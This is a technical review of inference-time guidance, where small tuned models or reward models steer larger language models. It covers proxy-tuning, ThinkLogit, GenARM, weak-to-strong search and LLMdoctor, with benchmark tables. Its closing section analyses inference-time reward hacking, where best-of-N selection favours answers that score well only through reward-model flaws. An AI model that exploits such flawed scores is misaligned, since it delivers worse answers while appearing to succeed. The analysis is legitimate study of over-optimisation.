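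The experiments covered three model families. The Llama 2 models had 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the Falcon models had 7 and 180 billion. The Llama 1 base models had 7 and 65 billion, but the largest available tuned version, Vicuna, had 33 billion. The systems answered 256 everyday requests from an Anthropic dialogue dataset and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and measured helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

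Larger pretraining mainly improved factual accuracy, while larger tuning mainly improved helpfulness. Averaged over the model families and datasets, up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one, with smaller gains in helpfulness. This 70% is measured from the small tuned model, so any gain must come from adding the large base. That makes it a stricter measure than the gap closed, which is measured from the untuned target.

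The weak point is the use of GPT-4 as the judge. On 100 answers from a 40B Falcon model, GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers chose that model because about half of its answers contained an error, so guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. They then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them. Hurried crowdworkers may well be poor fact-checkers, but a larger independent check would make the result more convincing. The broad pattern is plausible, since a small model's tuning can hardly supply facts that the small model never learned.

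Separate rewards can also be mixed. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B Llama 2 model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then took a weighted average of the two implicit rewards. Changing the weight moved the system smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one gave more helpfulness for the same rate of harmful answers.

They also tested whether the formula needed something like contrastive decoding's plausibility constraint, to guard against enormous ratios between tiny probabilities. Their filter applies the large model's correction only to the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the tuned guide's probability. Other tokens keep the tuned guide's probability, apart from the final rescaling. On Llama 2, the 95% filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter filters at 90%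 and 80% raised them to about 0.35. Helpfulness stayed between 66.8 and 67.2.

So the filter made little difference in proxy-tuning, whereas contrastive decoding collapsed without its constraint. This is probably because proxy-tuning multiplies the ratio by the tuned guide's own probability, which is usually very low for a nonsensical token.

### Running three models at once

Each new token requires one pass through the target and one through each guide. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so two 7B guides should add about 20% to the computation for a 70B target but more than double it for a 13B target.

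Liu and colleagues measured larger delays. Proxy-tuned text took about 2.4 times as long to generate as text from a directly tuned model at 13B, and about 1.5 times as long at 70B. Most of the extra time came from running the three models one after another. A trial version that ran them at the same time on separate processors was about as fast as a directly tuned model, but it needed more hardware.

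The software implementation can affect speed even more than the number of models does. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applied the same kind of guidance to models that reason about images, using a 7B model to guide a 32B model. A standard implementation took 19,133 seconds to complete a set of mathematics problems, and an optimised one took 578 seconds with about the same accuracy.

Chijiwa and colleagues used one guide instead of two. They trained a single network to output the reward for each token, rather than tuning a small model and dividing its probabilities by those of its earlier version. Their method was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning and used less time and memory. But it needs a specially trained reward network, so it can't use the many pairs of tuned and untuned models that developers have already released.

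Speculative decoding speeds up proxy-tuning more than any other method that leaves the generated text unchanged. The small tuned model drafts each block of tokens, and the large and small base models each check the block in one pass. Speculative decoding also speeds up contrastive decoding.

With a 70B Llama 2 target, 7B guides and blocks of eight tokens, this raised the speed on ELI5 questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, nearly 2.5 times as fast. The directly tuned 70B model generated 9.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding, which it could also have used.

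Drafting works because the tuned guide and the full system usually agree. *Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that works for any way of combining models. If the drafting model gives a token probability *q* and the combined system gives it probability *r*, the software accepts the token with probability *r*/*q*, or always if *r* is larger. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafting model gave less probability than the combined system did. The output then follows the combined system's distribution exactly. In the three-token example at the start of this section, the system would accept the tuned guide's draft 96% of the time.

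The large model is often most useful where the full system differs from the tuned guide. Mitchell and colleagues found that, in an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the two differed little over most of the text but strongly at the number of calories. Liu and colleagues instead compared the guided system with the untuned target. They found that the guides changed the most likely token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the task, and most often near the start of a response.

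## What proxy-tuning transfers: instructions, code, tasks and reasoning

Liu and colleagues turned a base model that could barely answer a question into a usable assistant by changing a quarter of its output tokens or fewer. Their targets were Llama 2 base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and their guides had 7 billion. They transferred three kinds of training. For instruction-following, the tuned guide was Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta had trained on example dialogues and then on human preferences. For programming, it was CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on code. For trivia and arithmetic, they tuned the guides themselves, on about 88,000 trivia questions and 7,500 word problems.

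### Scores on instructions, code and narrow tasks

AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests, and its score is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen prompts a model with hateful statements about a group of people and measures how often a classifier judges the continuation toxic, so lower is better. The open-ended TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. CodexEval (better known as HumanEval) and DS-1000 contain Python problems, and the score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. All figures are percentages.

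| Test | 7B tuned guide alone | 13B base | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B directly tuned | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 82.5 | 2.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, chat guide | 23.0 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 0.0 | 70.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 49.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
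| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 38.6 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| CodexEval | 68.9 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| TriviaQA, trivia guide | 55.8 | 36.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM, arithmetic guide | 40.6 | 6.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

Guidance closed an average of 91% of the gap at 13B and 88% at 70B on the five instruction-following scores. With the trivia and arithmetic guides, the averages were 84% and 87%.

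These averages depend heavily on how badly the base models did. When asked to name actors who started on Broadway, the 13B base model repeated a line from Yahoo Answers until it reached the length limit. The 70B base model's 9.6% on GSM is also a poor measure of its arithmetic, because the prompts contained no worked examples. The older LLaMA 65B solved 51.0% of the same kind of problem when O'Brien and Lewis included worked examples in its prompt. So a good prompt can provide much of the improvement that the chat guide provided here, and perhaps more.

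Beating the tuned guide alone is a harder test. With the chat guide, the 13B system beat the guide by only 0.7 to 3.4 points, except on ToxiGen, where it did 0.1 points worse. The 70B system beat the guide by 3.3 to 9 points, which is better evidence that the large model contributed something.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, the guided targets beat the directly tuned ones. At 70B, 92.3% of the guided answers were true, compared with 85.8% after direct tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage its stored knowledge, while guidance leaves that knowledge intact. But on the multiple-choice version, the directly tuned 70B model led by 9.1 points. The open-ended advantage may therefore come more from how the guided target phrased its answers than from its knowledge.

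The arithmetic guide transferred even an arbitrary answer format. Its training solutions put equations in double angle brackets and the final answer after four hash symbols, and more than 99.7% of the guided targets' answers also put the final answer after four hash symbols. Answers in the correct format could still be wrong. The first GSM test problem is to work out how much Janet earns from the eggs her ducks lay each day. With the chat guide, the 13B target correctly worked out $18. With the arithmetic guide, it used the training format but subtracted 28 eggs from 13 to get 15, and answered $30.

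Tuning every weight directly is also not always the best way to train a model. Liu and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On TriviaQA, proxy-tuning the 70B model (62.7%) nearly matched full tuning (63.1%), but LoRA reached 75.3%. On GSM, LoRA did worse than proxy-tuning at 13B (32.4% against 43.9%) but better at 70B (63.0% against 53.9%). Training the 70B model with LoRA took about 15 times as long as tuning the 7B guide on the same hardware.

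### Which tokens the chat guide favoured

Liu and colleagues analyzed the instruction-following results for the 13B target. At each step, they took the guided system's most likely token and subtracted the base model's probability for that token from the guided system's. A large difference means the guides strongly influenced the choice.

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" compared the two sides of each equation on GSM. In "16 − 3 = 13", writing the left side requires a plan for solving the problem, while the right side has only one correct value. The average difference in probability was 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right, so the guides did more to set up the steps than to calculate the results. But some of this contrast would probably appear with any guide, because once "16 − 3 =" is on the page, a base model already gives "13" a high probability, which leaves little room to raise it.

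On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues listed the words whose probability rose most. The top ten included "Here", "Additionally", "There" (as in "There is no scientific"), "common" ("is a common myth") and "provide" ("I cannot provide"). These words introduce an answer, challenge the question's premise or decline to answer. They take both findings as support for the idea that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. But the list covered only words that occurred at least 100 times. Names, dates and technical terms rarely occur that often in answers to 817 varied questions, so the method would have missed most changes in factual content.

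Raising α strengthens this shift in style, which may explain why it made answers to TruthfulQA more truthful but eventually less informative, since a refusal makes no false claims but gives no useful information. More refusals in return for fewer errors might be acceptable in a medical helpline but not in a brainstorming tool. At α = 1, guidance raised the 70B target's share of true answers from 60.0% to 92.3% and lowered its share of informative ones only slightly, from 93.6% to 92.8%.

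### Transferring long reasoning

Through a different kind of training, reasoning models learn to write out long working, try alternatives and go back when something looks wrong. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a logit offset can pass on these habits. Its method, ThinkLogit, is proxy-tuning with a reasoning model as the tuned guide and α = 1.

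The main target was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The tuned guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small mathematics model further trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Each system answered every question eight times, in at most 8,192 tokens each time. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The preference-trained guide had extra training to suit this target. The directly tuned model is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

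| Test | 1.5B guide alone | 32B target alone | Guided target | With preference-trained guide | Directly tuned 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |

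The guided target beat both the unguided target and the guide on every test. Averaged over the six tests, it closed 30% of the gap to the directly tuned model and 45% of the gap to a model tuned on only 1,000 examples. Its margin over the guide was sometimes tiny. On AIME, which has 30 problems a year, the difference between 18.8% and 19.2% is one correct answer out of 240. The science and programming results are more impressive, because the target was already much better than its guide on those tests and still gained about five points.

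A 7B guide raised the 32B target's scores to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.9% on AMC 2023. The comparison doesn't include the guide's scores when working alone, so it doesn't show how much the target added.

For the preference-trained version, Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs of answers to mathematics problems in which one model was right and the other wrong, then trained the guide to prefer the right one. Pairs in which the target was right trained the guide to leave good answers alone, while those in which the guide was right trained it to make stronger corrections. Scores improved on three of the four mathematics tests but fell on programming, probably because all the training problems were mathematical. The benefit also depended on using both kinds of pair. On AMC 2023, a guide without this extra training scored 62.2%. Training on just one kind of pair lowered that to 57.2% or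 51.9%, and training on both gained only about five answers out of 320.

The original 1.5B guide also raised scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, for instruction-tuned targets from three other families: Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and EXAONE 3.5 32B. EXAONE gained 25.9 points. The guide was built from a mathematics model, so gains in science or programming would have been stronger evidence of general transfer.

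In another experiment, the target was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, already a strong reasoning model, which scored 45.8% on AIME 2024 and 35.0% on AIME 2025. The tuned guide, a 1.5B model with additional reinforcement learning, scored 30.0% and 23.8%. Adding the effect of the guide's reinforcement learning raised the target's scores to 47.5% and 37.9%. The gains are only four and seven answers out of 240 on each exam, but they came from a guide much weaker than the target.

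To test whether ThinkLogit did more than lengthen the target's answers, Zhang and colleagues tried two other ways of lengthening them. One replaced the end of the answer with "Wait", which often made the target repeat the same conclusion in a loop. The other put an example of long reasoning in the prompt. Both were generally less accurate than ThinkLogit, and sometimes less accurate than the target alone. The researchers also counted words associated with trying alternatives, backtracking and checking, which were rare in the target's own answers and common in the guided ones. The count is weak evidence by itself because it includes ordinary words such as "but", "also" and "again".

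Guidance could also keep the target generating text without making progress. In a geometry problem, it repeatedly derived the same condition for more than 1,000 tokens, then guessed. In a game puzzle, it correctly worked out that a stack of 21 game tokens was a winning position, but a few lines later it listed 21 among the losing positions and lost track of the pattern it needed. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering α when the text starts to repeat, so that the target can abandon a bad line of reasoning.

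### Visual reasoning and image generation

*ProxyThinker* steered the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images, with α set to 0.5. The tuned guides were three 7B models trained by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. One of them, VL-Rethinker, also has 32B and 72B versions, so guidance can be compared with direct tuning. The first three tests in the table cover mathematics with diagrams, MMMU covers knowledge of many academic subjects, and R1-Onevision-Bench mixes subjects with an emphasis on reasoning. The figures are percentages.

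| Test | 7B guide alone | 32B target | 32B guided | 32B directly tuned | 72B target | 72B guided | 72B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.9 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| MathVerse | 54.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| MathVision | 32.3 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| MMMU | 56.7 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
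| R1-Onevision-Bench | 47.2 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |

Across three guides, two targets and five tests, accuracy rose in 23 of 30 cases, fell in six and stayed the same in one. Every gain was under four percentage points. One guide, OpenVLThinker, raised the 32B target's MathVision score from 38.4% to 40.8% but lowered the 72B target's from 38.1% to 36.2%.

The training method also affected how well the guide's skill transferred. In a smaller experiment with a 7B target, the researchers tuned one 2B guide on 15,000 spatial questions with supervised learning, which imitates given answers, and another with reinforcement learning. The supervised guide scored higher by itself (61.0% to 58.4%), but it left the target's accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.5% instead of 62.7%, while the other guide raised it to 66.3%. Supervised training can still transfer well, as it did for the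 arithmetic guide in Liu and colleagues' experiments and the main guide in ThinkLogit. Those guides may have transferred better because their training text spelled out the reasoning.

Values of α from 0.1 to 1.0 generally helped the 32B target. As α approached 1.5, the target's accuracy fell towards that of the small guide. *ProxyThinker* treats the guide's own score as the limit for an infinite α, but the formula has a different limit. With a very large α, the system picks whichever token gained most from tuning, even if both the target and the tuned guide give that token a low probability. Very strong guidance could therefore do worse than the guide alone.

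Image generators show a similar pattern. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) studied flow models, which start from random noise and predict at each step how to change it into a picture. The method added the difference between a tuned and an untuned 2.5B model's predictions to those of an 8B model. This raised the 8B model's score from 0.68 to 0.90 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The small tuned model scored 0.93 alone, so combining it with the large model did not improve on its score. On most measures, quality rose as guidance got stronger and then declined, which Xie and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation.

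### Does tuning only bring out what the target already knows?

A common explanation for these results is that tuning adds little knowledge and mostly changes how a model uses the knowledge it already has. If so, a small model can learn the change with little compute, and a large model can apply it to its greater knowledge.

Some of the visual results fit this well. OpenVLThinker scored 25.3% on MathVision, only 0.2 points above its untuned version, yet its offset raised the 32B target's score by 2.4 points. The guide is therefore very unlikely to have supplied the missing answers. On MMMU, which depends more on knowledge, none of the guides made much difference.

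If guidance only makes a target's existing good answers more likely, the unguided target should catch up when it can try each question many times. *ProxyThinker* found this on a subset of MathVision. The 32B target did better with guidance on the first attempt, but with more attempts it solved more problems without guidance. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on AIME 2025. Four guided attempts beat sixteen unguided ones, and after sixteen attempts the system with the preference-trained guide led by about 17 points.

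The guides' training may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers it already sometimes produces, whereas ThinkLogit's guide was trained on the reasoning of a much larger model and could have learned methods new to its model family. But the evidence is thin, because 17 points on AIME is about five problems, and the unguided target might have matched the guided one if given more than sixteen attempts.

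The explanation fits programming worst, because completing a Python function is a natural task for a base model. Unfamiliarity with the format can't easily account for the 13B target's jump from 33.7% to 65.7% on CodexEval, so the offset must have transferred some programming skill. Liu and colleagues found that knowledge of events can also transfer to a limited extent. A guide trained on recent news raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on current affairs by 2.3 points.

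In three of four comparisons, the larger guided target wrote worse programs than the guide alone, though it should have written better ones by combining the guide's new skill with its own broader knowledge. On DS-1000, which tests the use of data-science libraries, the 7B guide alone solved 53.6% of the problems, the guided 13B target 42.8% and the guided 70B target 50.6%.

Liu and colleagues suspect that general pretraining at a larger scale stops helping once a small model has specialised. The large model contributes its difference from the small base model to the tuned guide's predictions, and both base models were trained on much less code than the guide. Double counting may also be a problem. The 70B base model already solved 62.0% of CodexEval, so it had much of the ability the guide gained from its extra training, and the offset boosted those predictions a second time. On these results,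 a good 7B coding model would often produce better programs on its own than by steering a general model almost twice or even ten times its size.

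## Reward models and search: small models that score the large model's text

A guide can also steer the target by scoring its text. The guide doesn't need to write well to do this, because recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. This was the case for Razin and colleagues' 1B route-checking model.

The simplest method of this kind is *best-of-N selection*. The target generates N complete answers, a reward model scores each one, and the software returns the answer with the highest score. This method needs only the target's finished text, but it uses a lot of compute. With N = 16, the target generates sixteen answers for every one the user reads, and it completes even those that go wrong in the first sentence. Scoring the text as it grows would let the software drop a bad answer early, but developers train most reward models only on complete answers.

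### Scoring an unfinished answer

For each pair of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, training usually adjusts the reward model to minimise

−log σ( *r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected) )

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

This training doesn't determine what score a partial answer should get. For example, if an answer about removing stains has reached "mix the bleach with", the advice is ordinary if the next word is "water", but the mixture gives off toxic gas if the next word is "ammonia". The right score therefore depends on how the target is likely to continue.

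ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced in 2024, uses a reward model to score unfinished responses. At each step it takes the target's most likely next tokens (ten by default), appends each one to the text so far, and scores each result with the reward model. It then multiplies each reward score by a chosen weight and combines it with the target's own score for that token. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found that at the default weight of 1.5, ARGS produced gibberish in longer answers to open-ended requests, so they lowered the weight to 0.4, the largest value that avoided the problem.

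Another method, Transfer-Q, continues each candidate before scoring it. In Xu and colleagues' test, it extended ten candidates by 20 tokens each for every token it chose. With a 7B target and a 7B reward model, it took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, while ARGS took 7.7 seconds.

*Controlled decoding*, which Mudgal and colleagues proposed in 2023, moves this work to training time. Developers sample complete answers from the target for many prompts, score them, and use the scores to train a *value function*, a network that predicts the final score from a partial answer. During generation, the software multiplies each token's probability by exp(value/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so a token becomes more likely if high-scoring answers tend to follow it. A smaller β means stronger steering.

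The forecast is approximate. It assumes the target will continue unsteered, although the software keeps steering it. It also predicts the average score, while the exact rule for steering one token at a time uses the average of the exponentiated score.

Value functions can be hard to train as well. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one on the last hidden layer of an 8B target. With Qwen3-8B, controlled decoding with this value function raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 on one dataset and from 2.95 to 3.10 on another, but ARGS reached 3.23 and 3.26. With Llama 3 8B, controlled decoding brought no improvement. This kind of value function must also be trained separately for each target, because it takes that target's activations as input.

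### GenARM: a reward for every token

Xu and colleagues changed the form of the reward itself. Their guide is an ordinary language model, and its score for an answer is the sum of the log probabilities it gives the tokens:

*r*(*y*) = Σ log *p*(guide)(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Because the score is a sum, each token has its own share of it, and the guide can score the next token without seeing the rest of the answer. The training data are still pairs of complete answers. The loss is the earlier one with the new score put in:

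−log σ( β_r × [log *p*(guide)(preferred) − log *p*(guide)(rejected)] )

where β_r is a constant chosen before training. When the target writes, the software samples each token from

*p*(new) ∝ *p*(target) × *p*(guide)^(1/β)

Suppose the target gives "water" a probability of 0.5 and "ammonia" 0.2, while the guide gives them 0.6 and 0.01. The target's odds of water over ammonia are 2.5 to 1. With β = 1, the guide multiplies those odds by 60, making them 150 to 1. With β = 2, it multiplies them by the square root of 60, making them about 19 to 1.

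Xu and colleagues prove that limiting rewards to sums of log probabilities doesn't rule any out. For any reward, subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible answers to a prompt gives a log probability. The amount subtracted is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the differences between answers don't change. The proof concerns whole answers, but GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token, so it has the same token-by-token error as proxy-tuning.

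Unlike proxy-tuning, GenARM doesn't subtract the predictions of an untuned guide. It therefore needs one fewer model, but the guide's general tendencies in generating text still affect the combined predictions. Even if the guide had no preference training, the formula would multiply the target's predictions by those of a smaller language model.

In a first test, the guide and target models each had 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the methods' answers to 300 prompts. It preferred GenARM's answer to ARGS's in 65% of comparisons and ARGS's in 26%. GenARM won 48% of comparisons against a model tuned directly on the same preferences and lost 45%.

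Xu and colleagues tested small-to-large guidance on Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which had been trained on worked examples but not yet on preferences. They trained one 7B guide on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built from AI feedback, and used it to steer all three. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 requests and uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better. Its *length-controlled win rate* corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Each model's answers were compared with those of Tulu 2 7B. The guided model beat the model tuned directly on preferences at 7B and almost matched it at 13B. At 70B, guidance closed more than 70% of the gap between the unguided model and the directly tuned one.

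These results depended considerably on the opponent. With GPT-4's answers as the opponent, guidance at 70B closed just over 60% of the gap in length-controlled win rate and 50% in raw win rate. Best-of-16 selection with a conventional 7B reward model now had a higher length-controlled win rate than both GenARM and the directly tuned 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short answers, which the length correction favours when the opponent is as wordy as GPT-4. GenARM still beat best-of-16 at every size when the judge compared the two directly, and its target model wrote one answer instead of sixteen.

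Several guides can also act at once, each with its own exponent. Xu and colleagues trained one 7B guide for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then used both to steer a 65B target. Changing the exponents shifted the balance between the two aims without further training. In one example, a user asked how to make a tweet appear to come from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness suggested using the president's profile photo, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, using both guides with equal exponents, warned about impersonation and suggested a parody account.

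### Weak-to-strong search

Best-of-N selection applies the guide only at the end of the answer, while GenARM applies it at every token. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) falls between the two, using the guide to choose between passages. It scores each candidate by the log ratio that serves as proxy-tuning's implicit reward. For a partial answer, this ratio reflects how much the expected final reward has changed since the start. All the candidates start from the same prompt, so the one with the highest ratio has the highest expected final reward.

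The search has three settings: the number of partial answers to keep (W), the number of continuations to try for each (K) and the length of a continuation in tokens (L).

1. The search starts with W empty answers.
2. For each partial answer, the target samples K chunks of L tokens, which gives W × K candidates.
3. The two guides compute the log ratio for the whole text of each candidate so far.
4. The software keeps the W candidates with the highest ratios and discards the rest.
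5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all the answers are complete. The software then returns the one with the highest ratio.

In a made-up round with W = K = 2, the search has kept two partial answers, A and B, with scores of 1.2 and 0.8.

| Candidate | Score before | Log ratio of new chunk | Score after | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with first new chunk | 1.2 | +0.5 | 1.7 | no |
| A with second new chunk | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 | no |
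| B with first new chunk | 0.8 | +1.4 | 2.2 | yes |
| B with second new chunk | 0.8 | +1.1 | 1.9 | yes |

A log ratio of +1.4 means that the tuned guide gives the chunk about four times the probability the untuned guide does. A was ahead before this round, but both of its continuations scored lower than both of B's. If the software had kept only one partial answer, it would have dropped B before this round. In the next round, the target writes two new chunks for each of B's two continuations.

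The guide models don't use the target model's logits, so they can score its output as plain text. Best-of-N selection is the special case of chunk-level beam search in which the beam width W is 1 and the chunk is the entire answer.

### How sampling limits the guide

Best-of-N selection can raise an answer's probability to at most N times its original value, because the guide can only choose among answers the target has written. If the target writes an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-4 returns it at most four times in a million, however high the reward model scores it.

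In weak-to-strong search, a similar limit applies to each round. The search can make an answer of *m* chunks at most W × K^*m* times as probable as it would be without the search. For a 300-token answer with 30-token chunks and W = K = 2, that is 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048 times. Shorter chunks allow stronger steering because they add rounds. A logit offset has no such fixed limit, since a large enough difference between the guides can make almost any token nearly certain.

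Sampling limits the damage from a guide with flawed scores, because every chunk is something the target could have generated anyway. It also limits what a good guide can prevent. If 99% of a target's answers to a request are harmful, all four samples will be harmful about 96% of the time, and best-of-4 will then return a harmful answer.

### Results with 7B guides

Zhou and colleagues first used guides built on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to steer targets of 774 million to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to continue film reviews positively and to summarise Reddit posts. A separate reward model stood in for human judgement. Search did best among the decoding methods on summaries. On film reviews, proxy-tuning did better than search where all the models shared a vocabulary, using the best of five strengths tried. Zhou and colleagues suggest that swapping single words, such as "love"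 for "hate", is enough to make a review positive, while a good summary requires choices about whole phrases.

The harder test was AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. The targets were already instruction-tuned, and the guides were two pairs of 7B models released by other developers. Alone, the tuned Zephyr guide scored 13.2% and the tuned Tulu guide 9.5%. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent. Best-of-N used as many samples as the search had candidates per round, 16 for the 7B and 8B targets and 4 for the others.

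| Target | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

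Two guides that scored far below Llama 3 70B still improved its score by 3.5 and 4.7 points. The weaker guide brought the larger gain, so a guide's own score is a poor measure of how well it ranks answers. Much of the benefit came from sampling several answers and ranking them. With the Zephyr guides, best-of-4 accounted for 3.6 of GPT-3.5's 4.1-point gain, and search added the other half point, or about four answers out of 805. Search added more for the Llama targets. Proxy-tuning with the same guides made little difference to Llama 2 70B, which scored 15.5% with Zephyr and 16.6% with Tulu.

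Zhou and colleagues did not tune the large targets directly, so these figures don't measure how close guidance comes to direct tuning. The gains may also partly reflect the biases of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Two other reward models, with 13 and 34 billion parameters, also scored search above best-of-N for every target, so the result is less likely to depend on one judge. But models trained on similar preference data can share biases, and human ratings would be stronger evidence.

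### LLMdoctor: rewards from the target's own predictions

GenARM learns from one preference per pair of answers, so its training has to spread the credit over hundreds of tokens, including words like "and" that had nothing to do with the preference. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the tokens that matter before training the guide. It prompts the target once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, then compares the log probabilities the target gives each token of an existing answer under the two prompts. Tokens with a large difference, which separate good behaviour from bad, get a positive reward in preferred answers and a negative one in rejected answers. Tokens with a small difference get no reward.

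The guide then learns from these rewards over every stretch of an answer as well as the whole. Training makes the guide's probability of continuing from one point to another match the change in estimated value between them. During decoding, the method raises each model's probabilities to an adjustable power and multiplies the results, much as in GenARM.

When the guide and target were both 7B models, GPT-4o preferred LLMdoctor to GenARM in 58.5% of comparisons and GenARM to LLMdoctor in 34.3%. Shen and colleagues also used a 7B guide to steer Tulu 2 targets of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and report that this beat direct tuning at all three sizes on AlpacaEval 2. At 70B, the length-controlled win rate was 82.5% with the guide and 82.0% with direct tuning, a difference of about four answers. Both systems were compared against Tulu 2 7B and beat it easily, so the test may not distinguish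 them well.

Shen and colleagues argue that there is a limit to how well earlier methods can perform. They prove that as the guide's exponent grows toward infinity, the system always picks the guide's most likely token, so the large model copies the small one. The proof also applies to LLMdoctor, which combines the models in the same way. At moderate exponents, the proof doesn't rule out a contribution from the large model.

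The source of LLMdoctor's rewards is a bigger concern for anyone who wants a trusted guide, because the guide learns which tokens matter from the target, the model whose trustworthiness is in doubt. If the target has a bad behavior that doesn't change between the helpful and unhelpful prompts, the tokens involved get no reward, and the guide may never learn to suppress that behavior.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

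All these methods favour high-scoring text, but the scores are imperfect. The highest of many scores is especially likely to be too high, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses this *winner's curse* for best-of-N selection.

Suppose a reward model scores all the target's possible answers, and each answer is ranked by score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). In this hypothetical case, true quality equals rank for the bottom 95% of answers, but the top 5% are worthless and score well only because of a flaw in the reward model.

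| Number of samples (N) | Average rank of chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

A few samples help because they mostly replace poor answers with good ones. But with 64 samples, there is almost always at least one worthless answer, and it gets the highest score.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as N grows, average true quality either always moves in one direction or changes direction once. They call the result the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows quality to keep rising, to fall from the start, or to fall and then recover. Whether over-optimisation occurs depends on how the score and true quality are related.

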